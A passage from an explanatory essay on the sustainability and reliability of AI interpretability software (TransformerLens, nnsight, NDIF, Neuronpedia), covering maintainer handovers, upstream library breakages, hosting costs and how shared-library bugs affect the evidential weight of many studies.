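
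Without the money, existing experiments would have kept running, but users would have lost fixes and support for new models. That support was already behind, and Larson recalls that the number of open requests for specific models kept growing. A researcher who wanted to study the latest Qwen model would have noticed within months, while someone working on GPT-2 Small might not have noticed for years. The library's MIT licence allows anyone to copy the code, but someone would still have to maintain the copy.

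When Meyer needed to step back, Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 two months later. The project, which Nanda founded, had changed maintainers at least once before, since Meyer introduced himself as a newcomer in *TransformerLens 2.0*.

These handovers show that the library can outlast any one person's involvement. But the second was an easy case, because Larson had worked with Meyer in an earlier job, had followed the redesign since summer 2025 and had contributed code since the autumn. Meyer also remained available for questions while Larson finished the release. This is close to the side-by-side learning that Naur recommended. The handover doesn't show that a stranger could have taken over from the code and documentation alone, and a project can't count on its maintainer having a former colleague who is willing to take over.

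Larson is trying to make it easier for outside contributors to do the most common job, writing an adapter for a new architecture. One plan is to document the process so that they don't need to know the loader's internals. Another is a tool in which Claude drafts the adapter from Hugging Face's code. If these work, a future maintainer will have less to learn from their predecessor.

The other libraries may be just as exposed. Neuronpedia's April 2026 update credits the news about SAELens to David Chanin and the news about circuit-tracer to Michael Hanna. Other people contribute to both, but probably few of them could take over at short notice.

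### A change in the software underneath

According to Dumas, a change in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library silently broke many experiments. In Qwen and Llama models, `output[0]` had selected the activations for the whole batch of prompts, but after the change it selected only those for the first prompt.

A test on a single prompt could easily miss the problem. Suppose a script adds a vector to a layer's activations at every token position. The script works correctly on a batch of one prompt with either version, but on a batch of eight, the new version leaves seven prompts untouched. An intervention that actually lowers a logit by 2 on every prompt would appear to lower it by 0.25 on average, and the researcher might conclude that the layer hardly matters.

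Other scripts would have crashed. Code that takes the last token's activations with `output[0][:, -1]` should get one vector per prompt. After the change it gets a single number for each token position, and the next step will often fail on an input of that shape. The crash is the better outcome because the researcher can see that something is wrong.

Dumas reports that nnterp's tests caught the change on the first day. These tests run when a model is loaded, so they check the version of Transformers on the user's own machine. A library's ordinary tests run before its release and can't detect a change that Hugging Face makes afterwards. The test that failed was probably the one that checks whether outputs have the expected shape. Only nnterp users got the warning, and researchers who used nnsight directly had to find the problem themselves.

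Researchers could instead keep using the old version of Transformers. This works for a finished study but not for long in active research, because support for new models usually comes with new versions. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.2 on 6 November. Release notes from March, copied under the heading *New Model additions*, describe changes to how the library numbers token positions and prepares inputs for generating text. They also mention a fix for some tokenizers that had lost a table for standardising characters in the move to version 5. Without the table, a tokenizer could split the same text differently and so give the model a different input.

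Some changes look worse than they are. In *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user reports that a small GPT-2 model gave different outputs after an upgrade. The differences were at padding positions, which are added only to make prompts the same length, and careful code ignores them.

### What depends on what

In this diagram, each item depends on the one it branches from. Some items appear twice because they can use either library.

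```
PyTorch
└── Hugging Face Transformers
    ├── TransformerLens
    │   ├── SAELens
    │   ├── circuit-tracer (default)
    │   └── ARENA (most interpretability exercises)
    └── nnsight
        ├── SAELens (accepts activations from nnsight)
        ├── circuit-tracer (optional)
        └── ARENA (function-vector exercises)
```

If TransformerLens failed, nnsight could replace it for much of this work. Hanna and colleagues built circuit-tracer to run on either library, and its nnsight version supports every language model on Hugging Face. They describe this version as slower and experimental, though. It also can't move parts of the model out of GPU memory while it computes a graph, so it may need a larger GPU.

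nnsight runs Hugging Face's code, so any error in that code also affects nnsight. A change like the one in version 4.54 would not have affected TransformerLens's old loader, but it could affect the new loader, which also runs Hugging Face's code.

The next break may come from TransformerLens itself. By default, circuit-tracer builds its model class on `HookedTransformer`, the old loader's class, which Larson intends to remove in the next major version. Hanna and colleagues described this design in November 2025. Unless they have changed it since, they will have to rewrite that part or require an old version of TransformerLens.

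Names cause a similar problem. SAELens's list of published SAEs identifies each one by a TransformerLens hook name, such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_post`. TransformerLens version 3 renames the hooks and translates the old names, but Larson says that version 4 may drop the translation. Software would then need a conversion table to match these SAEs to the right hooks, though a person could still work out where they belong. Old ARENA notebooks could fail for the same reason. These failures should at least be easy to notice, because a missing name normally produces an error.

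### Hosted services and who pays for them

The US National Science Foundation funds the computers that run NDIF. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service runs on Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois, and is free for research and teaching. Users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, so some researchers elsewhere already cannot use it.

Researchers can run nnsight on their own hardware, with very little change to experiments written for NDIF. Whether this can replace NDIF depends on the size of the model. GPT-2 Small runs on a laptop, but the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which would fill almost six of the H200 GPUs that Delta uses. If NDIF closed, the code would still preserve the knowledge of how to do experiments on large models, but many groups could no longer afford to run them.

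Neuronpedia has had less secure funding. In an early 2024 appeal on Manifund, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year, including $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases. Lin was doing all the coding, design and operations, and working more than 70 hours a week. By 9 February, earlier grants had run out and Lin was paying the bills personally. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from AI and similar problems, then funded Neuronpedia for a year.

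It is less clear who pays in 2026. In March 2025 Lin thanked the same fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and AISTOF, another AI safety funder. *Decode*, a donation page for Neuronpedia and SAELens, accepts money through Ashgro, a non-profit that hosts the project. Neuronpedia also collaborated with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NDIF in 2026, but they may not pay for its servers. It was still adding data in November, so there is no sign that it is about to close.

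If money ran short, visitors would probably lose the interactive tools first, because storing a page costs much less than keeping a model running on a GPU. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b* page is already limited in this way. Visitors can browse the features of Gemma 2 9B but can't run the model on new text, although they can request this.

Other people could rebuild much of Neuronpedia. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) released the site's code and more than four terabytes of data under an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and host them. The release covered all of the site's public data at the time, including over 60 million features and similar items from 11 models and over 50 million explanations. Neuronpedia's users are therefore better placed than visitors to OpenAI Microscope, who could not run that site themselves.

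Rebuilding Neuronpedia takes some work. According to the project's instructions, copied on the software directory ecosyste.ms, a private copy starts with an empty database and no model attached, so its owner has to import the data and set up a server for the model. By April 2026 users had made 98 copies, or forks, on GitHub, but a fork contains about 24 megabytes of code and none of the terabytes of data. The data are in a public storage folder that Neuronpedia manages. If the folder closed along with the site, only data that someone had already downloaded would survive. A university library or another laboratory could remove this risk fairly cheaply by keeping a second copy.

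Links in published papers would stop working, but the text of some would still be useful. A reader could recover the Texas group from the link in Hanna and colleagues' paper, recompute the graph with circuit-tracer and apply the same grouping. A link to an ordinary feature page gives only the model, the SAE and the feature's number, so the reader would have to find the SAE's weights and search for the example texts again.

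SAE weights are usually on Hugging Face, as are the language models and transcoders. Losing Hugging Face's hosting would therefore be much more serious than losing Neuronpedia. Many researchers have the popular models on their own disks, but a little-used SAE may have no other copy.

### One error in many studies

A common-mode error is a single mistake that affects many studies because they share a component. It may leave no sign, unlike a closed website or a missing maintainer, which someone will notice.

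Suppose ten research groups test the same claim. If each writes separate code with a 5% chance of a serious bug, the expected number of faulty studies is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If all ten use one well-tested library with a 1% chance of a serious bug, the expected number is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Sharing the library cuts the expected number of faulty studies by four-fifths, but a serious bug in it makes all ten studies faulty.

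| | Separate code | Shared library |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty studies | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is faulty | 40% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are faulty | About 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 100 |

This changes how strongly the groups' agreement supports the claim. Assume that a sound study supports the claim only if the claim is true, while a faulty one supports it either way. If the claim is false, all ten studies using the shared library will support it 1% of the time, so their agreement is 100 times as likely if the claim is true. The ratio would be the same for one study or a thousand. Two studies with separate code would both be faulty only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, which gives a ratio of 400. They are better evidence than any number of studies using the library, even though each has five times the chance of a bug.

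The difference matters most for surprising claims. A reader who starts at even odds should end up 99% confident with the library (a ratio of 100) and 99.8% confident with two separate programs (a ratio of 400), so the second implementation adds little. A reader who starts at 1% should end up at about 50% with the library and 80% with the separate programs.

The calculation is simplified. Real studies that share a library still have their own notebooks, and bugs in those notebooks can make the results disagree. A library bug may also affect only one model or one type of measurement.

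*The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) describes a bug that appears when TransformerLens runs GPT-2 on an Apple computer's graphics processor. On the standard test with two names, the correct name's logit should exceed the other's by 3.36. On the Apple graphics processor the difference was −0.99, so the model seemed to prefer the wrong name. The probability of the right answer fell from 67.7% to 0.0%, without any error message. The fault seems to lie in PyTorch's support for Apple's graphics processors.

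Balogh was studying attention heads that detect repeated words, and reran all eight experiments on an ordinary processor. The findings held, mainly because they concerned attention in the early layers, which the bug did not affect. Balogh also argues that the error would cancel out in the ablation experiments because it affected the runs with and without ablation equally. A constant error would cancel out, but an error that reverses the model's preference may not be constant, so the reruns are much better evidence.

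Balogh did withdraw one finding, but because of a flaw in the experiment's design that better software would not have prevented. An earlier version of the paper had classed a fourth head as a detector of repeated words. In that experiment, texts with more distinct words were also longer. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, the head behaved just like ordinary heads.

TransformerLens has also had errors of its own. According to its *Releases* page, version 2.3.0 added Gemma 2 2B and the next version, 2.3.1, corrected the attention scale for Gemma 2. A head divides its raw attention scores by this scale before softmax turns them into weights. If two raw scores are 32 and 16, a scale of 16 gives weights of 73% and 27%, while a scale of 15 gives 74% and 26%. An error that small would leave the model's text looking normal. According to TransformerLens, a number of models behaved more like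 the originals after version 2.9.0, and version 2.10.0 greatly improved accuracy again. People were publishing results with the library before these corrections.

Cases where a library bug overturned a published conclusion are much harder to find. The nearest is Bloom's ghost-gradient bug, which did change a conclusion but was in new research code rather than a shared library. The lack of other cases is only mildly reassuring, because the release notes don't list the papers a bug might have affected, and researchers have little reason to rerun an old study after each correction.

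### Does wider use make shared code safer?

People usually defend shared libraries by saying they are better tested. Hundreds of users run the code on different models, and once someone fixes a bug, everyone who updates gets the fix. Ten private scripts that only their writers read might contain ten bugs. This is a good argument, so the example gives the library a lower bug rate.

Users mostly catch errors that produce obviously wrong output. In *Qwen gives nonsensical output when used on 'mps'*, mistovek016 reported that a Qwen model produced mostly Chinese gibberish on a MacBook but worked normally on a cloud GPU. Balogh's bug was visible because researchers already knew which name GPT-2 should prefer. In a new experiment with no known answer, they could have mistaken a difference of −0.99 for a discovery.

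Automated tests don't depend on a visible symptom, but they cover only part of the code. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the tests ran 77% of the 741 statements in the library's core file. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the file had grown to 827 statements and the share had fallen to 66%. The number of statements that no test ran rose from about 170 to about 280. Coverage may have fallen because the developers had moved their effort to the new loader. A test can also run a statement without checking that its result is right, so these percentages are a poor measure of how many bugs remain.

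The test suite for version 3 compares each adapter's outputs with Hugging Face's. An adapter could pass and still attach a hook in the wrong place, because reading an activation doesn't change the output. Balogh's bug was the reverse, with correct attention inside the model but wrong final logits. Researchers therefore need to test the quantity their conclusion depends on.

Code can correctly implement a flawed method. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six failures that returned a plausible number instead of an error. One affects OLMo 2 and 3, which normalise an attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. A calculation that divides the output among the heads but skips this step gives a total about three times what the layer adds. The heads' contributions should add up to the actual change in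 the residual stream. A test that only checks whether they explain at least 90% of that change would pass at 300%, so it also needs an upper limit.

Another failure came from a test of how much of one direction in the activations lies inside the subspace spanned by a set of others. At the token where refusal is determined in OLMo 3, the activations vary in only about 14.7 effective dimensions, so a random direction would have roughly √(3/14.7) = 0.45 of its length inside any three-dimensional subspace. Reblitz-Richardson tested directions known to be related to morality and got scores of 0.40 to 0.47, no better than chance. A low score for refusal at that token would therefore not have shown that refusal is unrelated to morality.

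Two independent libraries could both do this calculation correctly and return the same misleading number. A test on a case with a known answer would expose the problem, and it takes far less work than building a second library. The evidence comes from one research programme on four models, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

### When a second implementation is worth its cost

The best evidence for building separate implementations of the same tool comes from Neuronpedia. In August 2026, it released interp-engine, software for reading and changing activations at 34 standard points in a model (Lin, 2026, *Introducing*). The developers checked its results on more than 50 models against Hugging Face and other interpretability software. They found several incorrect outputs in the other programs and helped fix them. Lin doesn't say which programs were wrong or by how much, so it is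 unclear whether any published result was at risk.

Neuronpedia mainly wanted speed, and reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on one large model. It would have built the engine anyway, so finding the errors cost it little extra. Few groups are in that position, and for them a rough calculation can help:

value of a check = chance of a serious bug × work that depends on the code × chance that the check finds the bug

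Suppose a function has a 1% chance of containing a bug, as assumed earlier, that ten studies of three months each depend on it, and that a second implementation would expose a bug 80% of the time. The check is then worth 0.01 × 30 × 0.8 = 0.24 months of work, or about a week, which is enough time to rewrite one measurement but not a library. If 500 projects of one month each depend on the function, the check is worth four months. It would be worth more for new code, which is more likely to have a bug, and for a result that people will use to decide whether a model is safe.

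Most researchers should start with quicker checks. The two-name test takes minutes and would have exposed the bug on Apple's processors. Comparing a model's logits with Hugging Face's would have exposed many of the old loader's errors. Repeating the main measurement in nnsight takes longer but also tests the hooks. A full second implementation makes most sense for calculations that have no reference to compare with, such as the edges of an attribution graph. Two programs, circuit-tracer and EleutherAI's attribute, already compute those edges.

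The second program also has to be independent, which is hard to ensure. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the new program repeats a bug in the library, perhaps because both developers misread the same paper. The chance that both are wrong in the same way is then 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3%, instead of 0.05% for fully independent programs. Coding agents greatly reduce the work of writing a second implementation, and Neuronpedia used them to build interp-engine. But an agent trained on TransformerLens code may copy the library's mistakes.

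TransformerLens's old loader provided an independent check on Hugging Face because it did its own calculations. Once the maintainers remove it, the field will have one fewer independent implementation. Neuronpedia's new engine could take over that role, because by default it runs on vLLM, which mostly has its own versions of the models.
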